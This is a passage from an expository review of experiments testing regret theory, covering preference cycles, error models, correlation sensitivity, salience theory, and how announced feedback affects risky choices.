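The reverse cycle never exceeded 2.5 per cent, and the imbalance was statistically significant in eight of the nine cases. For the two sets of larger prizes, cycles were most common when the display split the likely win's prize in only one question, as event splitting predicts. But cycles persisted when the display was consistent, and only 2 of 21 direct comparisons of individual questions showed a significant event-splitting effect. Humphrey concluded that event splitting might add to the cycles but was not needed to produce them. Larger prizes did not reduce the cycles much.

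### Random error

These studies all took the imbalance between the two directions of cycle as evidence that the cycles were not mistakes. Loomes and colleagues assumed that random errors would produce both cycles equally often. That assumption holds only if the transitive orders that lead to each cycle by error are equally common.

Suppose that everyone prefers the sure sum to the likely win, and the likely win to the long shot. A person who makes one mistake, choosing the long shot over the sure sum, shows the predicted cycle. The reverse cycle takes two mistakes. If people err on 10 per cent of questions, 8.1 per cent will show the predicted cycle (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 0.9 per cent the reverse (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). A population with transitive preferences would then show nine predicted cycles for every reverse one. In eight of the ten triples in 1991, the most common answers fitted this order,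 with safer options preferred to riskier ones.

The fourth triple shows how hard it is to distinguish cyclic preferences from error. Of 100 people, 23 made the predicted cycle and none the reverse. Birnbaum and Schmidt can reproduce the data almost exactly by assuming either that 23 per cent of people have cyclic preferences, or that nobody does and the error rates are 1 per cent for the first question, 9 per cent for the second and 31 per cent for the third. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti had used a model of the second kind in 1993, when they repeated the earlier experiments and attributed the cycles to error. However, the high error rate on the third question is a problem for this explanation. That question compares the riskiest option with the safest. For anyone who ranks the three options in the common order, these are the furthest apart in value and should be the easiest to choose between.

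Birnbaum and Schmidt's solution was to ask each question twice. If a person errs on a question with probability $e$, independently each time, the chance that she picks the first option and then the second is

$$e(1-e)$$

whichever option she truly prefers, and the chance of the opposite switch is the same. The number of people who change their answers therefore reveals the error rate without any assumption about transitivity. Repetition also allows a direct check, because a person with cyclic preferences should usually show the same cycle again.

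In California, 314 students answered the triple of \$10, \$7.50 and \$5 twice, with the columns always separate. The predicted cycle appeared in 25 people the first time and 22 the second, but only two people showed it both times. Estimated error rates were between 13 and 16 per cent, so if all of the first 25 had cyclic preferences, about 16 should have repeated the cycle. The reverse cycle was as common as the predicted one, appearing in 20 people the first time and 27 the second, with four showing it both times. An estimated 3 per cent of people had cyclic preferences of either kind, which was not significantly different from zero. Among 103 students in Hannover, the estimates were 7 per cent for this triple and 2 per cent for the one with prizes of 18, 8 and 4, both significantly above zero.

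These results are much less favourable to regret theory than the earlier ones, but the payments also differed. In 1991 every participant played one choice for money. Only ten of the Californian students did, and the Hannover students received a flat 5 euros whatever they chose, so they had little to regret.

A low rate of cycles could also mean that the researchers chose the wrong gambles, since regret theory does not require a cycle for every triple. Some sets of options, such as the rotated options X, Y and Z, remove that uncertainty. Birnbaum and Enrico Diecidue, who also repeated their questions, published an experiment in 2015 in which a general model that includes regret theory required cycles. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that the predicted cycles did not occur.

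### Changing preferences and fast answers

Even without error, a transitive person can appear to cycle if her preferences change from one moment to the next. Researchers who ask the same question many times often test for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, argue that someone can violate this condition without ever having a cyclic preference.

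Take a person who is equally likely at any moment to rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking is transitive. Yet she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. A better test is the triangle inequality, which every mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy:

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1$$

Here $P(A,B)$ is the proportion of times she chooses A over B. Her proportions give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

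However, the triangle inequality can miss real cycles. A person who follows one cycle half the time and its reverse the other half chooses each option in each pair half the time, so she easily passes the test even though both of her preference patterns are intransitive. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues, in which a person draws a new preference at random for every choice, with another way of analysing the data. Patterns of answers that people repeat can reveal a mixture of cycles that the overall proportions don't show.

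Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to test whether cycles come mainly from error. People tend to decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when they make most errors. If error were the main cause, most cycles should therefore include at least one slow choice. They examined two existing sets of repeated choices between gambles, and called a choice slow if it took longer than that person's median. In one set, participants broke weak stochastic transitivity in 21 per cent of possible cycles, and every choice was fast in just over half of these violations. In the other, they broke it in 15 per cent of possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 90 per cent of the violations. Using a stricter method that makes no assumption about the form of the errors, they also concluded that a substantial proportion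 of the violations were real.

The most common cycles in the study resemble those of 1991. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much bigger prize, which returned them to the starting point. Regret aversion could produce this pattern, but so could other causes, including the attention to striking payoffs that salience theory describes. The study is therefore good evidence that some preferences are cyclic, but much weaker evidence that regret causes the cycles.

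### Gambles fitted to each person

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same gambles. A regret-averse person may not cycle on gambles that do not suit her utility function, so an experiment could find few cycles despite considerable regret aversion. To address this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, first measured the utilities of 54 students in Rotterdam. They then gave each student 14 triples built from amounts of money equally spaced in utility for that student.

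One of the triples had the same structure as the worked example in the account of regret theory, with utilities of (4, 4, 2), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 3, 4) in three equally likely states. For a student with average utilities, option A paid about €76, €76 and €46, option B paid €46, €90 and €61, and option C paid €61, €61 and €76. With equally spaced utilities, even slight convexity in the regret function $Q$ predicts that the student will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The same gambles might not reveal regret aversion in someone whose utilities were spaced differently. The researchers also kept the number of columns constant and avoided prizes of zero to prevent event-splitting effects.

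Cycles made up between 6 and 20 per cent of the responses to each triple, compared with the 25 per cent expected if every answer were a coin toss. Predicted cycles were no more common than reverse cycles, averaging 4 per cent of responses against 6 per cent.

To test whether errors could have hidden the effect, the researchers simulated 120,000 regret-averse subjects. They varied the strength of regret aversion and the size of the errors, and included errors in the measurement of utility. The rate of cycles exceeded 25 per cent under every combination and was close to 50 per cent under the more realistic ones. In nearly all combinations, the predicted cycle was much more common than the reverse. The real students behaved quite differently from the simulated subjects.

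Yet the measurements had suggested that most students were regret averse. After the researchers excluded four people for confused answers, 35 of the remaining 50 had a convex $Q$. Across the whole group, students with a more convex $Q$ did not show more of the predicted cycles. Among students whose $Q$ was clearly nonlinear, predicted cycles increased with convexity, but none of these students cycled on more than three of the 14 triples.

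Prospect theory, fitted to the same measurements, predicted the students' choices better. In this theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, but they value each gamble separately. The apparent regret aversion may therefore have been distorted weighting of probabilities. A learner that fits a regret function to a person's choices could make the same mistake and correct for regret that had no effect. One weakness of the test is that the students' utilities came from gambles with two outcomes, while the gambles in the triples had three, and people may use simpler rules when choices become more complicated.

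### Cycles in the reverse direction

The reverse cycles in Baillon and colleagues' data need not all be errors. A person may choose the option that does better in more states, regardless of the size of each difference, a rule known as majority rule. In the worked example, B beats A in two of the three states, C beats B in two and A beats C in two. A person following majority rule therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, which is the cycle that regret aversion cannot produce.

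Some experiments have found many cycles of this kind. Birnbaum and Schmidt describe one by Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which about 55 per cent of participants cycled as the rule predicts. The participants saw nine past results of each gamble and no probabilities, and Birnbaum and Schmidt suspect that this format was crucial. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery is more likely than not to beat the next, and the last is more likely than not to beat the first. They found evidence of cyclic preferences, but Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences combined with errors could also explain their data.

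Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found imbalances in both directions within a single sample of people. Regret aversion cannot explain both, so researchers cannot safely treat the total number of cycles in a study as a measure of regret. Some may come from a rule with the opposite effect.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have looked at transitivity more broadly, without testing for cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility theory together, separately for each participant. For the vast majority of participants, violations of independence, the axiom that most rival theories give up, were small compared with violations of ordering (completeness and transitivity together), monotonicity, or both. Monotonicity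 means preferring a gamble that offers a better chance of winning at least a given amount, whatever that amount is. These results suggest that violations of ordering deserve more attention than they usually get, but they do not identify regret as the cause.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that violations of completeness and transitivity occur together in its data. Regret theory allows intransitive preferences but assumes completeness, so it can explain only part of this finding. Someone who cannot rank two options may choose between them inconsistently, which an observer could mistake for a cyclic preference.

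*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, on choices between options that differ in several features. Some participants violated transitivity, but much less often when the presentation helped them combine each option's features into an overall impression. Starmer and Sugden had seen a similar difference between grids and strips almost thirty years earlier. Both results suggest that the same person's choices may form a cycle when the display leads her to compare features across options, but not when it leads her to judge one option at a time.

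People also occasionally choose in cycles when no chance is involved. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 participants chose between ways of dividing a budget into three parts, and 69 of them were transitive throughout. In one of the cycles, a participant chose 25-50-25 over 42-32-26, 42-32-26 over 25-32-43, and 25-32-43 over 25-50-25. The choices involved no uncertainty, so no outcome could turn out badly and make the rejected budget look better. An experimenter who finds a few per cent of cycles in choices between gambles therefore cannot assume that regret produced them.

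### Low cycle rates and regret

A low rate of cycles is strong evidence against the specific claim that people add up state-by-state comparisons using a clearly convex regret function. Simulations by Baillon and colleagues show that such people would often make cyclic choices on suitable gambles, even if they made many errors. The claim now looks doubtful for choices between laboratory gambles.

The low rate is much weaker evidence about whether people anticipate regret. Regret in proportion to the shortfall never causes cycles, but it doesn't distort an observer's estimate of $u$ either. Regret that affects choices without causing cycles is a greater problem, and it can occur when people compare each outcome with the rejected gamble as a whole. Baillon and colleagues suggest that comparing the options may also help set the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. In either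 case, an observer could find a consistent ranking and wrongly conclude that it reflected $u$ alone.

Most experiments also offered few reasons for regret. The prizes were modest, and the participants were mainly students choosing between abstract gambles. Humphrey pointed out that in many of his questions people would never learn what the rejected gamble would have paid, so they may have anticipated very little regret. By contrast, if the shopper deciding on a breakdown policy declines it and the machine floods her kitchen, she will know exactly what the policy would have been worth. She also makes a single choice between buying and not buying, so her purchases may never include the three comparisons needed to reveal a cycle.

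Even a reliable cycle can come from consistent values. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies people who care about both the outcome they get and the one they would have got from the rejected option. Their preferences over these combinations can be consistent while their choices between options form a cycle. For them, winning £8 when the rejected option would have paid £18 is different from winning £8 when it would have paid nothing. An observer who records both results as £8 will mistakenly see an inconsistency.

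## Experiments that change which outcomes occur together

Experimenters can also test regret theory by checking for correlation sensitivity. They keep each option's prizes and probabilities fixed and change only which prizes occur in the same state. Regret theory predicts that people will change their choices, but expected utility theory and prospect theory do not. This test needs only one or two answers from each person, while detecting a cycle needs three, so mistakes are less likely to distort the result.

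### Two options with identical odds

Take three equally likely states and two options with these prizes:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Y | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Both options pay 0, 50 or 100 with a probability of one third each, so someone who saw only the odds could not tell them apart. X pays 50 less than the other option in the first two states and 100 more in the third. If utility is proportional to money and $Q(d) = d^{1.5}$, a gap of 100 has a weight of 1,000 and a gap of 50 has a weight of about 354. Weighting each state by its probability gives (1,000 − 354 − 354)/3, or about 98, in favour of X.

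That result does not depend on the particular numbers. The table has one large gap and two smaller ones that add up to it, so a regret-averse person chooses X whatever the shape of her utility function, and the experimenter does not have to measure that function first.

Someone who counts winning states chooses Y, which pays more in two of the three states. Anyone whose regret function is concave for gains also chooses Y, because two gaps of 50 outweigh one gap of 100. Someone whose $Q$ is linear is indifferent and may pick either. One answer from one person therefore proves little, so experimenters test whether the share of choices for X, across many people and questions, differs from one half.

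### Event splitting

The early tests used options with different odds, which made them harder to interpret. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, reproduces a question from a 1993 experiment by Starmer and Sugden. A riskier option pays 11 with a 45 per cent chance, and a safer one pays 7 with a 55 per cent chance. In one arrangement the two never pay out together:

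| Option | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 11 | 0 |
| Safer | 0 | 7 |

In the other they usually do:

| Option | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Suppose a regret-averse person has utilities of 0, 10 and 12 for prizes of 0, 7 and 11, and $Q(d) = d^{1.5}$. In the first arrangement she takes the riskier option, since 0.45 × 41.6 is more than 0.55 × 31.6. In the second, the riskier option's utility advantage when it wins is only 2, so she takes the safer one. A person with the same $Q$ whose utility is proportional to money takes the riskier option both times. A participant who never switches may therefore still be regret averse, so finding no switching is weak evidence against regret aversion.

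A positive result is ambiguous too. The second table shows the prize of 7 in two columns instead of one, and the event-splitting effect alone would make the safer option more attractive there, producing the same switch that regret theory predicts. An experimenter can separate the two causes by splitting the 55 per cent column of the first table into columns of 45 and 10 per cent, so that the prize of 7 fills two columns in both tables. Any switch that remains must come from the change in which prizes occur together. Starmer and Sugden found that changing the columns alone could shift choices considerably. With the columns held constant, the correlation effect was much weaker and no longer statistically significant, although choices still tended in the direction regret theory predicts.

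### Salience theory

Interest in these tests revived after 2012, when the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed salience theory. In this theory, a person's attention goes to states in which the two options pay very different amounts, and she gives those states more weight than their probabilities justify. She chooses A over B when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,w(a_s,b_s)\,\big[u(a_s) - u(b_s)\big] > 0$$

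Here $w$ is a positive weight that grows with the salience of the state and is the same whichever option she is evaluating. Under a property called ordering, a gap between prizes is more salient than any narrower gap it contains. Adding the same amount to both prizes makes a state less salient, so 50 against 0 stands out more than 100 against 50. One formula for salience that Bordalo and his co-authors proposed divides the gap between two prizes by their sum plus a constant. With a constant of 10 and a weight of 2 raised to the power of the salience, the three states of the X and Y example get weights of 1.78, 1.24 and 1.88. X's lead in the third state counts for 188 and its two deficits for 89 and 62, so salience theory also favours X.

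Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, prove that this agreement is no accident. Any salience model with the ordering property is a case of the general form of regret theory, with

$$\Psi(a,b) = w(a,b)\,\big[u(a) - u(b)\big]$$

For three prizes $x > y > z$, the gap from $x$ to $z$ contains both smaller gaps, so salience theory gives it a larger weight than either. The utility difference between $x$ and $z$ is the sum of the two smaller differences, so with its larger weight it counts for more than those two differences combined under their own weights, which is the definition of regret aversion. Conversely, the special form of regret theory is a case of salience theory, because $Q(d)$ equals $Q(d)/d$ times $d$, and the ratio $Q(d)/d$ can be read as a salience weight that grows with $d$ when $Q$ is convex.

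Researchers can therefore rarely distinguish the theories by observing choices between two options, though the theories explain those choices differently. In regret theory, a person compares prizes because she will care afterwards what the other option would have paid. In salience theory, the comparison only directs her attention, so printing two prizes next to each other might be enough to change her choice. A third option that she can see but not choose should also affect her choice under salience theory, but not under regret theory.

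Several experiments then reported the correlation effects that salience theory predicts. In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) repeated two kinds of these experiments. One group of participants saw questions in which the number of columns changed along with the correlation, as in the originals. Another group saw the same number of columns throughout. With versions of the Allais paradox, the first group reproduced the published pattern, but the second showed no consistent correlation effect. With Mao pairs, which are gambles with the same mean and variance but opposite skew, even the first group failed to reproduce the earlier finding. Loewenfeld and Zheng conclude that event splitting largely produced the earlier effects.

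Songyu He (2024), in *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, objects that keeping the number of columns constant does not remove every effect of the layout, because people may also favour the option with the higher payoff in more columns. In one Mao pair, the first gamble pays 135 with a 64 per cent chance and 60 otherwise, and the second pays 81 with a 64 per cent chance and 156 otherwise. When the display always has three columns, the first gamble has the higher payoff in two of them under one arrangement and in only one under the other. Salience theory predicts a shift towards the second gamble in the arrangement where the first is higher in two columns. The two effects could therefore cancel out, and a researcher would see no change in choices.

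### A test of the axioms

Songyu He also derived axioms for both theories and tested them online with 800 participants. The axiom for regret theory concerns two equally likely states. Suppose option A pays \$22 or \$5, option B pays \$25 or \$0.50, and utility is proportional to money. If the two higher prizes occur in the same state, B leads by \$3 in that state and A leads by \$4.50 in the other. If each option's higher prize occurs with the other's lower prize, A leads by \$21.50 in one state and B leads by \$20 in the other. A has the larger lead in both cases, so a person with any increasing $Q$ chooses A in both. More generally, the person chooses the option whose two utilities have the larger sum, regardless of which prizes occur together.

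Participants made a series of such choices as one prize rose, which showed the amount at which each person switched to the other option. After excluding 284 people who failed at least one of two basic checks, Songyu He compared switching points for the remaining 516. The rearrangement moved the average switching point by a statistically significant 37 cents in one pair of tasks and by 10 cents, which was not significant, in the other. About 40 per cent of people switched at the same point in both arrangements. About 55 per cent followed each of salience theory's predictions. Songyu He reads the aggregate results as support for both theories, but between 39 and 72 per cent of participants violated each main hypothesis.

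Some of these violations are probably noise, since any difference between two switching points counts as a violation. The results are also limited support for regret theory, because with two equally likely states, expected utility theory predicts the same unchanged choices, as does a version of regret theory in which $Q$ is concave. A population with no regret-averse people could therefore pass this test. Determining whether $Q$ is convex or concave requires at least three states.

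### Choices in the opposite direction

The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025; published in the *International Economic Review* in 2026). Participants chose between options like X and Y, with identical odds. Loewenfeld's thesis describes the experiments in detail. A wheel of fortune determined the state, and a table showed what each option would pay in each state. One option, here called the big winner, paid much more than the other, the frequent winner, in one state and slightly less in all the others. In one question with six states and prizes of 93, 75, 57, 39, 21 and 3, the frequent winner paid 18 more in five states and 90 less in the sixth.

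The first experiment took place in 2021 with 289 students at Renmin University in Beijing. Two online experiments followed in 2022, with 145 and 467 people, most of them employed. These numbers exclude anyone who failed an attention check. The students were paid for one choice drawn at random, and the online participants had a one-in-three chance of being paid the same way.

Regret theory predicts that people will choose the big winner more than half the time. With the ordinary display, the students chose it 48.1 per cent of the time, only marginally different from chance. The share was 45.1 per cent in the first online experiment and 39.0 per cent in the second, both significantly below one half. The effect was small by the usual standards, but in each sample it was in the opposite direction to the one regret theory and salience theory predict. It was largest in the questions with six states.

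A small preference between options with identical odds might have no practical importance, so the second online experiment also tested whether participants would give up money for it. In some questions, Loewenfeld and Zheng added a premium to every prize of one option, worth about 2, 6 or 18 per cent of its average payout. That option then offered better odds of reaching any given amount. Participants chose the worse option 15.2 per cent of the time when the premium was on the option that won more often, and 27.1 per cent of the time when it was on the option that won less often but by more. So some participants gave up money to be ahead more often.

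Participants varied widely around the average. Loewenfeld and Zheng used a statistical method to sort the 467 people in the second online experiment into four groups with similar patterns of choice. About 49 per cent behaved almost exactly as expected utility theory predicts, splitting their choices evenly when the odds were identical and nearly always choosing whichever option paid a premium. Another 17 per cent strongly favoured the frequent winner, choosing it 77 per cent of the time when the odds were identical and 67 per cent of the time even when the big winner paid more. A further 21 per cent leaned weakly the same way, and 13 per cent seemed to choose at random. None of the four groups favoured the big winner. When the researchers allowed seven groups, one moderately favoured it, but that group contained only 1.4 per cent of participants.

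These results conflict with earlier measurements, including those of Baillon and colleagues, in which most people had a convex $Q$. Loewenfeld points to a possible flaw in the method behind those measurements. Each amount a participant states becomes a prize in her next question, so she can improve her later gambles by overstating it, and overstated amounts look like regret aversion. It is unclear whether participants noticed this incentive, but Andersson and colleagues failed to reproduce the convex result with online workers in 2023.

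Most of the participants were Chinese, but the pattern also appeared in a separate experiment with 144 students in Toulouse. One option again had slightly better odds. In a six-state question, 87 per cent chose the better option when it was also the frequent winner, but only 59 per cent did when it was the big winner. With three states, the difference was smaller (90 versus 84 per cent) and only marginally significant.

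### Deliberate comparison and display

People might favour the frequent winner because they care which prizes occur together, or because a table draws their attention to the prizes in each column. To separate these causes, Loewenfeld and Zheng randomly assigned participants in the second online experiment to one of three displays.

In the ordinary display, each column was one state. A second display kept the same prizes in the same columns but changed which wheel colours triggered them, so that both options always paid the same amount. With the prizes from the earlier example, X and Y would both pay 100 on red, 50 on blue and 0 on green, but Y's row would list them in a different order, with its 0 under X's 100. So only the layout could produce a preference. A third display listed both options' prizes in the same order, but the colours made them occur together exactly as in the ordinary display.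 Participants had to match colours across columns to see which prizes occurred together.

| Display | Chose the big winner, identical odds | Chose the worse option when the frequent winner was better | Chose the worse option when the big winner was better | Strongly favoured the frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0% | 15.2% | 27.1% | 19% |
| Layout only | 46.1% | 9.5% | 15.4% | 9% |
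| States only | 43.3% | 12.9% | 25.1% | 22% |

Both causes had an effect, since the share choosing the big winner was significantly below one half in every display. The shares of 46.1 and 43.3 per cent do not differ significantly. The causes differ more clearly in the last column, where strong and consistent preferences for the frequent winner were more than twice as common when people had to compare states deliberately as when only the layout could matter. The result in the third display also counters part of Songyu He's objection, because neither option led in any column there, so a habit of counting columns cannot explain it.

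If people anticipated a different kind of regret from the one in the standard theory, we would expect them to compare options deliberately. Someone who hates finding out that she chose wrongly, and hates it nearly as much when the difference is small, would pick the option that is ahead most often. The results are evidence against regret aversion in the strict sense, but they leave open whether people anticipate regret at all.

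### Size or frequency

A simpler explanation is that people follow probability dominance, choosing whichever option is more likely to pay more, regardless of how much more. When states are equally likely, this is the same as majority rule. Under a concave $Q$, the size of each gap still matters, but less than proportionally.

For options like X and Y the two explanations agree, but five equally likely states are enough to separate them:

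| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 50 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| W | 50 | 0 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

The odds are again identical. W pays more in three of the five states, so a person who follows probability dominance chooses W. Someone with utility proportional to money and $Q(d) = \sqrt{d}$ chooses V, because V's two advantages of 50 add up to 14.1 after this weighting, while W's advantages of 98, 1 and 1 add up to 11.9. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered an experiment with about 90 students that tests the two explanations against each other by varying the correlation between the same options. The registration lists no results.

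### One regret term for everyone

A learner might try to correct for regret by assuming everyone has the same convex regret function, say $Q(d) = d^{1.5}$. The woman described earlier would pay up to £4.46 for a policy against a 1 in 100 chance of losing £100. This learner attributes everything above the expected payout of £1 to regret and infers that her utility is proportional to money. But she may be one of the many people who do not care which outcomes occur together. If so, she would pay this much because a large loss is disproportionately bad for her, and an assistant that relied on the corrected estimate would cancel cover she values.

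Correcting for regret aversion makes the error worse for people who favour the option that wins more often. Suppose another woman's utility is proportional to money and her regret function is $\sqrt{d}$. She would pay only about 1p for the same policy, because at any higher price the frequent small regret of wasting the premium outweighs the rare large regret of being uninsured. Losing the remaining £99.99 is about 9,800 times as bad for her as losing the penny. A learner that ignored regret would infer from her choice that it was only 99 times as bad, and the learner that assumed regret aversion would infer 21 times. A square root exaggerates the effect that Loewenfeld and Zheng found, but the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction for any concave $Q$.

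A regret term therefore has to vary between people, and its possible values must include zero and values that favour frequent small wins. Choices between options with identical odds can help a learner estimate this term, because they show which way $Q$ curves even if the learner doesn't know $u$. The learner would also need to vary how the options are displayed, since a preference that appears when prizes are lined up in columns may disappear when the same person chooses without a table.

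## Experiments that change what people learn about the rejected option

A more direct test of anticipated regret keeps the options the same and changes only whether people will find out what the rejected option would have paid. Researchers tell them before they choose whether they will find out. Expected utility theory and prospect theory predict no effect, because the prizes and their probabilities stay the same. If people choose differently anyway, they may be trying to avoid learning that the other option would have paid more.

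### Regret when a result stays hidden

Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023), in *Ignorance is bliss*, work out what hidden results imply for a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. Someone who takes the gamble and loses always knows that the sure amount would have been better, but someone who takes the sure amount feels regret only if she learns that the gamble would have won.

Their model makes regret proportional to the shortfall, with a weight of $\kappa$ (kappa). The gamble wins with probability $\alpha$, and a person who declines it learns its result with probability $\phi$ (phi). If losing has a utility of 0 and the sure amount has a utility of 1, she takes the gamble when the utility of winning is at least

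$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\kappa\,(1-\alpha(1-\phi))}{1+\phi\,\kappa}$$

If she is certain to learn the result, $\phi$ is 1 and the threshold is $1/\alpha$, the same as for someone who feels no regret. If she is certain not to learn it, the threshold rises to $(1+\kappa(1-\alpha))/\alpha$. With even odds and $\kappa = 1$, the two thresholds are 2 and 3.

Suppose winning is worth 2.5 to her. She takes the gamble if she will see its result either way, but takes the sure amount if doing so lets her avoid seeing the result. An observer who assumed expected utility would infer from the first choice that winning is worth at least 2 to her, and from the second that it is worth at most 2.

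An observer can safely ignore regret proportional to the shortfall only when people see the results of both options, because the regret they might feel about each option then cancels out. When one result can stay hidden, part of that regret disappears and the rest affects the choice. The observer can therefore misjudge $u$ even if the regret function $Q$ is linear.

Partial information can have a similar effect when both options are risky. If the chosen gamble pays the same in several states, that payoff does not reveal which of them occurred, so the person may not know what the other gamble would have paid. Cerrone and colleagues credit Humphrey with building this into regret theory in 2004.

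### Towards the safer or the riskier option

In everyday choices the safe option is often the one with a known result, so avoiding regret can look like caution. Zeelenberg and colleagues separated the two in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). People chose between a riskier and a safer gamble of roughly equal appeal, and everyone expected to see the result of the one they chose. Some also expected to see the riskier gamble's result whichever gamble they chose, and others expected to see the safer one's.

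Participants who knew they would see one gamble's result whatever they chose could avoid a comparison by choosing that gamble, because the other result then stayed hidden. They tended to make this choice, which protected them from regret. Regret aversion therefore increased risk-taking when the riskier gamble's result was always shown and reduced it when the safer gamble's result was always shown.

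Curiosity cannot easily explain this result. A curious person who will see the riskier gamble's outcome whichever gamble she chooses should choose the safer one, because she will then see both outcomes. Attention is harder to rule out, since telling people that they will see a gamble's outcome may make them think about that gamble more.

*Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) extended the method to investments and to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A proposer who will later learn the lowest offer the other player would have accepted may regret having been too generous. Expecting this information made proposers offer less, which was riskier because low offers are more likely to be refused.

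Inman and Zeelenberg found a similar pattern among consumers. More people chose the riskier product when they expected to learn how it turned out, and fewer did when they expected to learn about the safer one. The effect was larger when it was harder to switch products later. That fits anticipated regret, since a buyer who can easily switch has less reason to worry about a bad choice.

### Avoiding the result

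Cerrone and colleagues also ran an online experiment to see whether people would make an effort to stay ignorant. Participants chose between £3.50 for certain and a 20 per cent chance of £10. Before they chose, a computer drew a ball from a virtual jar and hid it in a box, so the gamble already had a result. Of the 943 people who started, 827 took the sure amount. The researchers then asked these participants whether they wanted to know what was in the box. Anyone who said no had to copy out a password of 20 random characters.

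Of the 757 people who reached this question, 110 (14.5 per cent) chose to copy the password rather than look in the box, even though there was an 80 per cent chance that the ball was a losing one and that looking would confirm they had chosen well.

Many of the others may also have expected some regret but been too curious to refuse. When the researchers later offered to reveal another participant's age, which was useless information, 25 per cent of the avoiders wanted it, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. For the result of that participant's gamble, the figures were 20 and 57 per cent. The password also discouraged avoidance. The 14.5 per cent figure therefore probably understates how many people expected regret, but these data don't show by how much.

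Just before the question, the researchers asked participants how they would feel if the winning ball turned out to be in the box. This could have had the opposite effect, by making people think about regret when they otherwise would not have.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers paired participants, who could avoid their own result only if their partner also declined to look. Among the avoiders who expected their partner to decline, 56 of 61 declined again. Among those who expected their partner to look, 20 of 46 looked as well. Most of the other participants looked whatever they expected their partner to do. The avoiders seem to have cared whether they could stay ignorant, as the model assumes.

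The experiment by Cerrone and colleagues is good evidence that some people dislike learning what they missed. However, participants avoided this information after they had chosen between the money and the gamble, so their avoidance does not show that the dislike influenced their choice. Cerrone and colleagues call the avoiders regret averse, but their behaviour also does not show whether one large shortfall weighs more than several small ones.

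### Feedback announced before the choice

The largest recent study to address that question is *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026). It reports six online experiments and one laboratory experiment, with 540 participants in total. In the online experiments, people chose between a gamble and either a sure amount or a much less risky gamble. They faced each problem ten times with results shown and ten times without. In three of these experiments they saw only the result of the option they chose, and in the other three they also saw the result of the option they rejected.

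Feedback increased risk-taking in all seven experiments. It did not help people choose the option with the higher expected value, and showing them the results of both options made them slightly worse at this. In four of the online experiments, participants were told before each block of ten choices whether they would see results. Taken together, these four experiments show more risk-taking from the first choice, before participants had seen any results to learn from.

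The model of Cerrone and colleagues predicts less risk-taking when people get feedback only on the option they chose, because a person can take the sure amount and never find out what she missed. In the experiment, people took more risks instead. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, since choosing the gamble was the only way to see how it turned out. At these stakes, curiosity seems to have been stronger than the wish to avoid regret.

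Risk-taking also increased when people saw both results whatever they chose, which curiosity cannot explain. This increase was close to zero when the gamble had a 10 per cent chance of winning and largest when it had a 90 per cent chance. When people saw only the result of the option they chose, the increase was about the same at every probability. Nasioulas and colleagues conclude that people who expect to see both results favour the option that is likely to come out ahead.

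This is not what regret aversion in the strict sense predicts. Take a 90 per cent chance of 40 points against a sure 36, with utility proportional to points and $Q(d) = d^{1.5}$. The gamble is ahead by 4 nine times in ten and behind by 36 otherwise, which gives

$$0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 216 = -14.4$$

so a regret-averse person takes the sure amount. If the gamble has a 10 per cent chance of 40 points and the sure amount is 4, the sign is reversed and she takes the gamble. Feedback should therefore make her less willing to take likely wins and more willing to take long shots. The participants' behaviour fits a concave $Q$ better. With $Q(d) = \sqrt{d}$, the first gamble scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6, or 1.2, so the person takes it.

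If $Q$ is concave, feedback should also make people avoid long shots, but in the new experiments feedback had almost no effect on how often people chose them. Nasioulas and colleagues suggest that the regret premium for the option more likely to win shrinks when its prize is small compared with the range of possible prizes. They introduced this idea to fit the results, so it needs a test on new data.

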